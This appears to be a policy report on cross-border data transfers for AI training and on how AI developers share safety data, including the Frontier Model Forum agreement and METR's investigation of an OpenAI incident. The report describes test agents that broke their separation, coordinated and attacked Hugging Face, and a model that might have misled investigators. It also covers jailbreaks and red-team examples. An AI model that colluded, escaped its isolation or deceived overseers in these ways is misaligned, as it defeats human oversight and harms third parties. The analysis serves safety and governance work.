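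noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) gives Schrems's group's view in its title. On the other side, Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, defend the Review Court against the claim that the ruling undermines it too. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework for the US government, told a conference that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and that most complaints are resolved before they reach it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and does not affect other transfer tools. The Commission's assessment continues.

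Klingvall's distinction is useful, but it does not answer Talus. An FTC that answers to the president may still pursue a company that breaks its promises, but it is no longer the independent body the Commission described. Latombe's appeal probably won't settle the point, because the General Court judged the adequacy decision on the facts of 2023. A new case could settle it, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting one in August 2026 but had not filed it by mid-November.

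The framework is therefore valid, and a hospital can rely on it today. Signing standard contractual clauses as well would be prudent, because they would remain usable if the framework were invalidated solely over the FTC's lack of independence. They would help much less if the Court of Justice found American limits on surveillance inadequate, because transfers under either mechanism depend on those limits.

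### What counts as a transfer?

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions, all of which must be met:

1. The GDPR applies to the sender's use of the data.
2. The sender discloses the data, or makes it available, to another controller or processor.
3. The recipient is outside the EEA, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

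The guidelines are clear about ordinary access to records. If an American engineer looks at scans on Lyon's computers while fixing a fault, Lyon has made a transfer, even if the scans only appear on her screen. If one of Lyon's own doctors opens them on a laptop in Boston, Lyon hasn't made a transfer, because the doctor is part of the hospital. An American company's European subsidiary can store scans in Frankfurt without a transfer, but handing them to the American authorities is one. A European processor also makes a transfer when it returns data to a controller abroad, even if the data originally came from there.

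It is less clear whether a federated update counts as a transfer. When Lyon sends its update to a server in America, the answer depends mainly on whether the update contains personal data. In the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the EDPS and the Spanish data protection authority warn against assuming that updates or the resulting models are anonymous. They say the controller should ask, before training starts, whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data, but add that reconstruction is difficult and works for only a fraction of the data. No EU court or authority seems to have ruled on whether sending an update abroad is a transfer.

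Some updates are probably personal data, because membership inference, which worked on companies' updates in MELLODDY, could reveal who a hospital's patients were. But if a hospital trains on 25,000 scans before each update, adds enough noise and finds that attacks fail even for its most unusual patients, it has a good case that the update is anonymous.

Under the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, an update could be personal data for Lyon but anonymous for the server's operator in America, and it is unclear whether Chapter V would then apply. The argument against applying it is that the operator cannot learn anything about a patient. The argument for applying it is that Chapter V is also meant to protect people from foreign governments, and an intelligence agency might be able to learn something the operator could not. For health data, the argument for applying it seems stronger, at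 least until a court decides.

The same test applies to the finished model. If it contains personal data, sending the file to Boston is a transfer. Boston's radiologists could instead send scans to a model on a server in Frankfurt, which keeps the file in the EEA. But each answer would concern a Boston patient, so the server's operator would be returning personal data to a controller abroad, which the EDPB treats as a transfer.

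A hospital that avoids a transfer still has duties. The EDPB expects controllers to consider the risks of foreign law whenever they use data outside the EU, and says some uses may be unlawful even without a transfer.

### Export rules in the United States and China

The GDPR's transfer rules protect individuals, so they stop applying once data is truly anonymous. A US Justice Department rule, in force since 8 April 2025, aims instead to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from foreign governments that could use them for espionage or blackmail, or to develop AI. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and covers companies and people with close ties to them. The rule still applies if the data has been stripped of names, coded or encrypted.

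China's rules apply to exports to any country. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, offers routes similar to the European ones: a standard contract, certification, or a government security assessment for larger or more sensitive exports. It relaxed the thresholds in 2024 but still treats health data strictly. Anonymous data is not personal information under Chinese law, but it can count as "important data", meaning data whose misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health.

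Suppose hospitals in Lyon, Boston and Shanghai each hold 25,000 coded scans, one for each patient, and a company abroad wants to license them.

| | Lyon (GDPR) | Boston (US bulk data rule) | Shanghai (Chinese export rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients the rules target | Anyone outside the EEA | Mainly people and companies tied to six named countries | Anyone outside mainland China |
| Does the number of patients matter? | No, one is enough | Yes, the rule starts above 10,000 for health data | Yes, a security assessment is required from 10,000 for sensitive data |
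| If the scans were fully anonymous | Rules no longer apply | Rule still applies | Rules apply only if the scans are "important data" |
| Remote access from abroad | Counts as a transfer | Counts as access | Counts as an export |
| What the hospital needs | Adequacy decision, contract clauses or a certificate | For a company tied to a named country, a special licence from the Justice Department; for others, a ban on passing the data on to the named countries | Government approval and usually each patient's separate consent |

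The American rule is the least flexible for a pool. Lyon can improve its position by removing details from its scans, and Shanghai can apply for approval, but Boston cannot lawfully license the scans to a Chinese company, even if it anonymises them or patients consent. Boston can hire a supplier tied to a country named in the rule only if it follows security requirements meant to keep the supplier from seeing usable data. The rule has exemptions, including one for research funded by the US government.

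The rule can also apply to trained models. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to people the rule covers. Selling to those people is illegal if the company knew or should have known that the chatbot could reproduce the data. The European approach similarly depends on what someone could extract from a model. By the same reasoning, a model update that revealed scans could be a problem, but the department does not seem to have addressed federated training directly.

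A pool that included both Boston and Shanghai would therefore be difficult to run on one server. Even with federated training, each round would send Shanghai a model trained on Boston patients' data. The hospitals would need good evidence that the model revealed nothing about those patients, and probably an opinion from the Justice Department before they started.

### India's framework for training

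India has tried to build some of these protections into the technology. Its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, known as DEPA, began as a way for people to share their bank records with lenders through licensed go-betweens, which pass on the data only with the person's consent. That system started in 2021, and more than 100 million people had linked accounts to it by late 2025. iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank run largely by volunteers, has since designed a version for training AI. It would work like this for a hospital:

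1. The hospital encrypts its dataset and lists it in a catalogue.
2. The hospital and the developer sign an electronic contract that computers can read. It names the datasets, the purpose and the privacy limits.
3. The developer sends its model and training program to a "clean room", which is a sealed area of a processor like the one described earlier for running a finished model.
4. Remote attestation identifies the program, and the hospital's system releases the decryption key only if the program and its settings match the contract.
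5. The program trains the model with differential privacy, and only the trained model leaves the clean room.

The contract can include a privacy budget, which caps the total ε the developer may use. If the budget is 3 and each training run has an ε of 1, the developer gets three runs. The hospital's system then stops releasing the key, so the developer cannot query the same patients' data enough times to learn about individuals.

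The design addresses a weakness of ordinary contracts, which are enforced only after someone has broken them. The developer could not start a second model without a new contract. But the design has the drawbacks of its parts, such as lower accuracy on rare cancers and reliance on the processor's manufacturer.

iSPIRT has published open-source software and worked examples, including one with Covid-19 data, and the Indian government's 2025 guidelines on AI governance describe the framework favourably. There seems to be no published account of a hospital or bank using it to train a model that went into everyday use. The success of the consent system for bank records is only weak evidence, because passing on a bank statement is much simpler than training a model in a clean room.

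DEPA would not replace the GDPR's transfer rules either. If Lyon sent encrypted scans to a clean room in India, the EDPB would want to know who could get the key. Keeping the key in France would put Lyon in a much stronger position, but training can't begin until the key enters the clean room, so Lyon would probably still need standard contractual clauses and an assessment of Indian law.

### Case A with a central server

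Suppose the developer stores all 100,000 scans on its own server in Virginia and acts as the hospitals' processor. The Munich and Lyon hospitals each make a transfer when they upload their scans. If the developer has joined the Data Privacy Framework, the hospitals can rely on the framework, with standard contractual clauses as a backup. They also have to tell patients that the data is going to the United States and which safeguards apply.

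If Boston's researchers can open the European scans on the server, they need a separate legal route for the transfer. Boston cannot use the Europrivacy seal and probably cannot join the framework, so it would have to sign the clauses with Munich and Lyon. The company that labels the scans would also have to sign them if it is outside the EEA in a country without an adequacy decision. Lyon's patients could then bring a claim directly against the labelling company if an employee kept 5,000 scans, which they could not do under Lyon's contract with the developer alone.

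Boston's own scans stay in the United States, so Chapter V does not apply to them. But if the labelling company were in China, Boston would have to meet the Justice Department's security requirements, and choosing another company would be simpler.

The hospitals could instead rent a server in Frankfurt from a European company. The scans from Munich and Lyon would then stay in the EEA, but any access by the developer's engineers in America would still be a transfer. Boston could send its scans to Frankfurt without a European transfer tool, because the GDPR doesn't apply to its handling of American patients' records. If Boston licensed the scans commercially, the American rule would require a contract barring the recipients from passing them on to the six named countries. Getting the scans back would be harder, because the company in Frankfurt would be making a transfer by returning them.

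### Case A with federated training

With federated training, the scans stay where they are, and the legal work concerns the updates, the engineers and the model instead. The hospitals should put the server in Frankfurt rather than Virginia, so that individual updates from Munich and Lyon never leave the EEA and Boston receives only the average after each round.

Boston could still learn something from the average. In the earlier example the three hospitals' average was 0.715, of which Boston had contributed 0.245. Boston could subtract its share and divide the remaining 0.470 by 0.65, the combined weight of Munich and Lyon, which gives their average of about 0.723. Because that average covers 65,000 patients, Boston could learn much less about any one of them from it than from Lyon's own update. The hospitals could add noise in Frankfurt before sending out the average, though this would reduce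 accuracy somewhat.

The hospitals should still treat each round as a transfer and have Boston and the developer sign the clauses at the start. The pool will then already have a legal route for its transfers if a regulator later decides that the averages are personal data. If the regulator decides they are anonymous, the hospitals will have lost only some lawyers' fees. They will need contracts in all three countries anyway, because courts in Munich and Lyon may not recognise an American trust.

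They also have to control remote support. The developer's engineers will want to log in when training fails, and each login that shows them a European scan is a transfer. Lyon could require the engineers to work only on test images, or have its own staff make the repairs while the engineers advise by phone.

The hospitals need to decide separately whether to export the finished model, since Boston and the developer will both want a copy. The signed permits that Fenoglio and Treleaven propose can cover training and export separately. Lyon could therefore permit training in Frankfurt but withhold the export permit until tests showed how much the model revealed about Lyon's most unusual patients. Withholding the permit would not stop someone who already had the file, so the hospitals would have to keep the final version on the server until all three had signed.

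## What safety data do AI developers share today?

The hospitals in case A would pool scans, each showing one patient. The developers in case B hold test records, error logs and customers' messages, and a single file may name several people. Real developers already share some records like these with competitors, investigators and governments, mostly on terms the developers helped to write.

### Whose data is in the records?

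Red-team data comes from people or programs that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. For example, a tester might persuade a shop's chatbot to reveal a secret discount code by pretending to be the manager. The record would hold the tester's messages, the chatbot's answers and perhaps the tester's name. If the tester had asked for a local politician's home address and the chatbot had given it, the record would also hold the politician's personal data.

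Incident data records harm or near-harm. If an AI scheduling assistant sends a dentist's appointment reminders to the wrong patients, the engineers investigating the fault will save a log with the patients' names, phone numbers and appointment times, and probably the name of the receptionist on duty. The patients never chose to use the assistant, and their appointments may count as health data.

Misuse data, such as the scam requests in case B, can cover even more people. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that claims to come from a parcel company and demands a €2 fee. The user pastes in a list of phone numbers and signs the message with the name of one of the company's real employees. Together with the account details, the record holds data on a suspected fraudster, the intended victims and the uninvolved employee.

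A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, is red-team data if a hired tester wrote it and misuse data if a customer did, even if the wording is identical. The tester knew the developer would study the prompt, but the customer may not have.

### Why one developer's records are not enough

When a developer closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can open another with a competitor the same day. It is hard to say how often this happens. In June 2026, Chris Meserole told a US congressional subcommittee that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in cyberattacks, citing separate reports from Google and Anthropic (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). These reports are consistent with attackers moving between services, but they don't show that any particular group did.

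Some events are also too rare for one company to learn much from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Each company's share of those incidents would be too small to train a detector.

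Having few examples also makes a detector hard to test. Suppose each of the three developers in case B has 20 confirmed examples of a rare scam, and its detector catches 18 of them. That is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If a shared detector caught 54 of the 60 pooled examples, the plausible range would narrow to between 80% and 95%. The gain would be smaller if one scam ring had sent the same few messages to all three developers.

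### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers share safety information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Meserole directs. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum began in 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing this information. At first it alerted researchers at the other companies to work that a member had already published, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on abusers of its models, and held briefings on it.

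The members' lawyers and technical experts then spent about a year defining what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

1. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that let someone get past a model's safeguards or interfere with how it works. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data.
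2. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
3. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human direction.

The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't cover the fraud detector in case B. The Frontier Model Forum defends this narrow scope in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), arguing that clear categories bring together the teams that build defences and give them information they can use. The scope is a reasonable start, but most people defrauded with the help of chatbots are victims of ordinary crime.

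In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members had shared. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are biology or cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. In May, the Forum reported that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

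Neither report gives numbers, and an outsider cannot tell how many jailbreaks the companies exchanged, whether all six contributed, or which safeguard improved and by how much. The Forum has an interest in presenting its scheme as a success, and the companies have reasons to keep the details from attackers. The reports are therefore decent evidence that competitors can exchange sensitive material, but weak evidence that this has made their models much safer.

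The Forum plans to admit other leading developers, starting with a pilot, and to explore sharing with governments. It also wants to host tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Who checks the nine permitted uses?

A company that receives information under the agreement may use it only in nine ways. The table shows how each applies to a jailbreak that one member has shared with another.

| Permitted use | What the recipient could do with the jailbreak |
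|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Add it to a profile of a known attacker |
| Safe development of models | Generate artificial variations and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what staff should do if somebody uses it |
| Model evaluations | Include it in automated safety tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen the filters that should have stopped it |
| Safety research | Study why it works |
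| Safety guidance development | Update its internal safety policies |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Scan its own service for similar prompts |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same weakness in its own systems and repair it |

The list works like the GDPR's purpose limitation, but a contract imposes it, and it also protects company information that is not personal data. Most of the descriptions repeat the restriction in some form, such as "solely for safety and security purposes". The descriptions are more specific than many privacy notices. A recipient could not, for example, use a rival's test results to decide which product to launch next.

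Model training is harder to police. Suppose one developer shares 5,000 prompts that expose gaps in its model's knowledge of chemistry, together with the correct answers. For safety, a competitor may train its own model on them to recognise the dangerous prompts, but the same training could make that model better at chemistry, and the competitor could sell the improved model.

Nobody outside the companies seems to check for forbidden uses of the shared information. The Forum's published accounts mention no auditor and no penalty. A member that suspected a breach could presumably complain or stop sharing, but it cannot see what its competitors train. The threat of losing access to everyone else's information probably deters obvious cheating. A stronger arrangement would keep the shared material on an independently run server, where members could test their models against it without taking copies.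 The Forum's plan to host tools could be a step towards this.

The three publications on the scheme listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* also do not mention personal data or privacy law. They discuss intellectual property, competition law and companies' fear of penalties. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on information sharing under competition and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had given to the government, but he did not ask for guidance on privacy.

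The members' contract, which the Forum does not seem to have published, may cover data protection. Much of what members share may contain no personal data, since a jailbreak is often just a piece of text. But the second category covers "potential threat actors", and the permitted uses include profiling them. Such a profile can be personal data, so the companies need to know whether data protection law allows the exchange.

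### Reports that the law requires

The Forum separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Participants in voluntary sharing give and receive information continuously, while an incident report normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event serious enough to trigger a legal duty. The Forum thinks voluntary channels are better for near misses and early warnings.

The EU's AI Act contains two such duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, report to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four things:

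- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, adds deadlines for the first report. A signatory has two days to report a failure of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of serious harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to the company. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

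These duties would do little for case B. A scam letter that costs one victim €500 is unlikely to count as a serious incident. Mandatory reports help governments notice patterns, but the authority that received one would not pass the messages on to other developers, who need them to train detectors.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. The warning comes from the companies that would have to report, but it is plausible, because an engineer who expects every near miss to reach a regulator has a reason to keep quiet. A rule that sharing removes the duty to report would be worse, because a company could avoid reporting a serious incident by telling its competitors first. Voluntary sharing should therefore neither create nor remove a duty to report.

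Governments have also begun to set up ways to warn each other. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. It is unclear which incidents the channel would cover, or whether it would ever carry companies' records.

### What METR received from OpenAI

OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026 shows how much a developer may reveal when it chooses to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, an internal research prototype that it never meant to release mainly drove the attack. A public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran about 5% of the agents. The AI Act's duties concern models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that they cover an attack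 driven mainly by a model that nobody could buy.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another American AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes two main sets of records. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

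At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the attack. METR pointed out the gaps in an early draft, and OpenAI then provided a much larger set. To test whether that set was complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. METR could run this check because it had two records of the same events, the messages and the transcripts, so other investigators have good reason to ask for more than one.

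OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the investigation.

- It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.
- METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report had more than 100.
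- METR could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems itself, though it could ask for more data and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.
- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR needed that access because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. It gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had also powered some of the attacking agents. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. An investigator who depends on a company's own model to read the company's records is less independent than one who can use another model.

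In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI, which cited reporting and research suggesting that the company "may have limited an independent audit". The published terms partly support this, since OpenAI did restrict the period and the questions. But METR disclosed those limits, said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it, and praised the company for being forthcoming. METR also admitted considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and said that this affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its findings.

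The restriction on training matters most, because METR argues that investigations should ask how an agent's motives arose from its training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked into this and found that its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour. METR did not check that finding, so the public must rely on OpenAI's account for the most useful lesson.

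The arrangement resembles a secure processing environment, which suits an audit but gives other developers nothing to train on. It might still expose personal data, because the agents used stolen credentials, some of which may have identified people at the companies they attacked.

Authorities can also demand records. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, in late August. Records that engineers wrote to learn from a mistake may then become evidence against their employer. The Forum thinks fear of this is one reason companies share less.

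### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

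The three dismissed employees dispute this account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruitment work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

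OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific violations or connect them to METR or the attack, so nobody outside the company can judge which account is right. The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI punished people for sharing incident records, or that the researchers mishandled anything.

The dispute could still make other employees cautious. The letter says colleagues are afraid to speak, and warns that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. It also says that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. An employee who has to decide alone which details are sensitive can lose their job if the company later disagrees.

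The three developers in case B could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing which staff may send which records to whom, and who checks the records first. For example, an engineer in Dublin might remove the phone numbers from 200 scam messages and send the messages to a competitor. If a manager later objects, the engineer should be able to point to the rule that allowed it.

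## Does the GDPR stop developers from sharing safety data?

The GDPR neither bans sharing safety data nor permits it in general. What a developer may send depends mostly on how much each record reveals about people. A written rule about who may send what would protect the engineer in Dublin from an angry manager, but the developer would still have to answer to the data protection regulator.

Suppose a fraud ring uses the Dublin developer's chatbot to write text messages that demand a €2 parcel fee. The ring pastes in 300 phone numbers and signs the messages with the name of a real employee of the parcel company. The developer could warn its two competitors by sending them any of the following:

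- a description of the scam
- the texts of the ring's requests, with names and phone numbers removed
- the full conversations between the ring and the chatbot
- the ring's account details, such as email addresses, payment cards and internet addresses

### Why consent seldom works for misuse data

The ring would refuse to consent. Even if its members had agreed to such sharing when they opened their accounts, they could withdraw their consent at any time, and would do so as soon as they suspected trouble. The 300 people whose numbers the ring pasted in have not agreed to anything, and the developer would have to use their numbers to ask for their consent.

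The GDPR's contract basis does not justify sharing safety data. It covers what a company must do to provide the service a user signed up for, and a chatbot can answer a user's questions without sharing them with a competitor. The intended victims have no contract with the developer.

Consent can work for hired testers, who know that the developer will study their prompts and can decide before they start. The consent must be freely given, which is more plausible for a freelancer who earns the same either way than for an employee whose manager is asking. If a tester later withdraws consent, the developer can usually delete the tester's name and keep the prompt. But testers can consent only for themselves, so if one gets a chatbot to reveal a local politician's home address, the politician has not agreed to anyone sharing it. The simplest remedy is to have testers write prompts about invented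 people.

### What the GDPR offers instead

Legitimate interest is the most promising legal basis. The European Data Protection Board's final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) explain its three conditions.

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. "Improving safety" is probably too vague, but "detecting requests to write payment scams" should pass. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 had already given the development of an AI system that detects fraudulent content as an example. The interest may also belong to someone else, such as the 300 intended victims.
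2. The personal data must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work just as well. If a description of the scam would be enough, the developer may not send the conversations.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends on what they could reasonably expect, what might happen to them and how the company protects them.

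Three recitals (numbered paragraphs in the GDPR's preamble) help with the first condition. Recital 47 fits case B best because it recognises a legitimate interest in using personal data that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud.

Recital 49 does the same for network and information security, which it defines as a system's ability to resist accidents and malicious acts (DATUREX, *Recital 49*). Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping the spread of malicious code (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*). A jailbreak that makes a chatbot reveal other customers' data would qualify. A request for a scam message probably would not, because it doesn't harm the developer's own systems.

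Recital 50 covers companies that report a possible crime to the authorities. The Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that a commercial company cannot in principle rely on legitimate interest to share data with the police for preventing, detecting and prosecuting crime. The two are consistent if the recital covers reports about a particular suspected crime and the judgment rules out routine sharing. On that reading, the Dublin developer could report the parcel ring to the Irish police but could not send them a daily feed of suspicious prompts. Neither the recital nor the judgment covers a report to a competitor.

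A legal obligation is a separate legal basis for processing personal data. When the AI Act requires a developer to report a serious incident, the developer may include the personal data needed for the report. Sending a copy to a competitor would need a different basis.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, gives developers another reason to look for misuse. It bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Its preamble mentions abuse detection and ways to track and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". This strengthens a developer's case for monitoring its own service but does not authorise passing the evidence to competitors.

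Purpose limitation also applies. Users gave the developer their messages to get answers, and the developer kept them to run its service. If it never told users it would share them, it has to check the sharing against the five compatibility factors. For new messages, it could avoid that test by stating in its privacy notice that it exchanges evidence of fraud with other developers, though it would still need a legal basis for doing so.

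### How much detail may a competitor see?

The table gives the likely answers for the parcel scam. Sharing and training have separate columns because a developer may be allowed to do one but not the other.

| What the developer has | Is it personal data? | Legal basis | Is sharing it with a competitor compatible with running the service? | Is training a fraud detector on it compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
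| Description of the scam | Normally not | None needed | The test does not apply | The test does not apply |
| Requests without identifying details | Often | Legitimate interest | Probably | Yes, in most cases |
| Full conversations | Yes | Legitimate interest, for selected conversations | Doubtful | Probably, if each developer trains on its own |
| Account details | Yes | Legitimate interest, and probably a specific law | Only to stop fraud, with strong safeguards | No, because the detector does not need them |

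The GDPR does not apply to a description of a misuse method, such as a developer's note that users ask for a text message demanding a small parcel fee, and then for ten versions that spam filters will miss. It would apply if the note added that the requests came from the owner of the only phone shop in a particular village, because that would identify a person. The developer also needs a legal basis for reading the messages behind the description, and legitimate interest should cover that.

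A competitor could have a language model write 5,000 requests that match the description, and then train a detector on them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft about collecting training data from websites, suggest that developers consider such synthetic data before they collect personal data. The same reasoning applies to fraud. But synthetic requests may lack the slang, spelling mistakes and tricks of real ones, so the developers would still need some real requests, at least to test the detector.

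If the developer replaces every name and number in users' requests with a placeholder, the requests are still personal data in its hands as long as it can match them to accounts. Under the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, they might not be personal data for a competitor that has no realistic way of identifying anyone.

However, fraud rings reuse their texts. If the parcel ring pasted the same request into a competitor's chatbot, the competitor could search its own logs for the wording and find the account. The text would then identify the user to the company that most needed the warning. The developers should therefore treat these requests as personal data, even though many will turn out to be anonymous.

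Legitimate interest is a good legal basis for this sharing. The purpose is close to preventing fraud on the service, and nobody should lose an account over a text alone. The main objection is that people who type into one company's chatbot do not expect another company to read what they write. A novelist who asked for a convincing scam letter could have pages of her unpublished book sent to a competitor, and removing the names would not protect her much. Staff should therefore confirm that each request was a real attempt at fraud before the developer sends it.

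Some frauds become visible only over several messages. A user might ask for a letter of condolence, then a paragraph about an unpaid funeral bill, then a line with new bank details. No single request looks suspicious, so the developer can argue that it needs the whole conversation. But the conversation also reveals much that is unrelated to fraud, such as the user's job, family and worries.

The developer could justify sending a few such conversations after cutting the irrelevant parts. Sending every conversation its software had flagged would probably fail the necessity test, because federated training would be less intrusive. The developers would share model updates instead, which would reveal far less than the conversations.

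Sharing an email address can do a person the most harm, because a competitor can use it to close or refuse their account. The detector does not need the address to recognise the wording of a scam, so including it in the training data would fail the necessity test. The developers would need account details for a different task, finding out whether one ring has accounts with all three of them.

Replacing each identifier with a code calculated from it, known as a hash, would not make the list anonymous. An Irish mobile number has seven digits after its prefix, so each prefix allows 10 million numbers. An ordinary computer can calculate the codes for all of them in seconds and see which ones match those in the list.

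The developers could avoid the compatibility test if their work counted as scientific research. A published study of how fraudsters use chatbots might qualify under the six indicators in the EDPB's draft guidelines, but retraining a commercial detector every month probably would not. Under the same guidelines, running a research database can itself count as research, for example if only qualified researchers with approved projects can use it, in a secure environment. The three developers could set up such a database for outside researchers studying fraud, but they could not then use it to train their products.

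### Suspected crimes and sensitive details

Even with a legal basis, the developers face two further restrictions. Article 10 of the GDPR allows the use of personal data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises this use with appropriate safeguards. A list of suspected fraudsters may well fall under this rule.

The Court of Justice held in 2019 that information about criminal proceedings counts as criminal offence data even if they did not lead to a conviction. It is less clear whether a company's own suspicion counts. British data protection law expressly includes alleged offences. A broad reading would cause problems for any company that keeps records of suspected fraud, even if it never shares them. But a narrow reading would give someone who has never been charged less protection than a convicted criminal,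 so the developers would be unwise to rely on it.

Much misuse is not a crime. Someone who gets a chatbot to swear has probably only broken its terms of service, so Article 10 would not apply. The parcel ring is different because it collected phone numbers and prepared messages to send. Calling its members "policy violators" instead of "fraudsters" would make little difference if the record described the same conduct.

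The developer therefore needs a national law that allows the exchange. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 permits the use of such data when necessary to prevent loss of property, subject to safeguards. The Dublin developer could argue that warning its competitors protects the 300 people on the list. Other countries have their own rules, so a competitor established in another member state might not be allowed to keep what the Dublin developer was allowed to send.

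Article 9 is the other restriction, and it has no general exception for preventing fraud. If the fraud ring writes to a real woman about her cancer treatment, her diagnosis is health data. The Meta judgment makes the rule stricter for large pools. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. The developers should therefore filter out health details before they pool any messages. They should do the same with incident data, since engineers can learn why a scheduling assistant sent reminders to the wrong dental patients from a log with invented names and appointments.

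The Digital Omnibus's planned exception for leftover sensitive data may not solve this problem. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, excludes from the exception any sensitive data that users provide to an AI system while it is in use. Misuse data is mostly what users typed into a chatbot. If the final law keeps this limit, the exception might cover an illness mentioned on a scraped web page but not one mentioned in a scam request.

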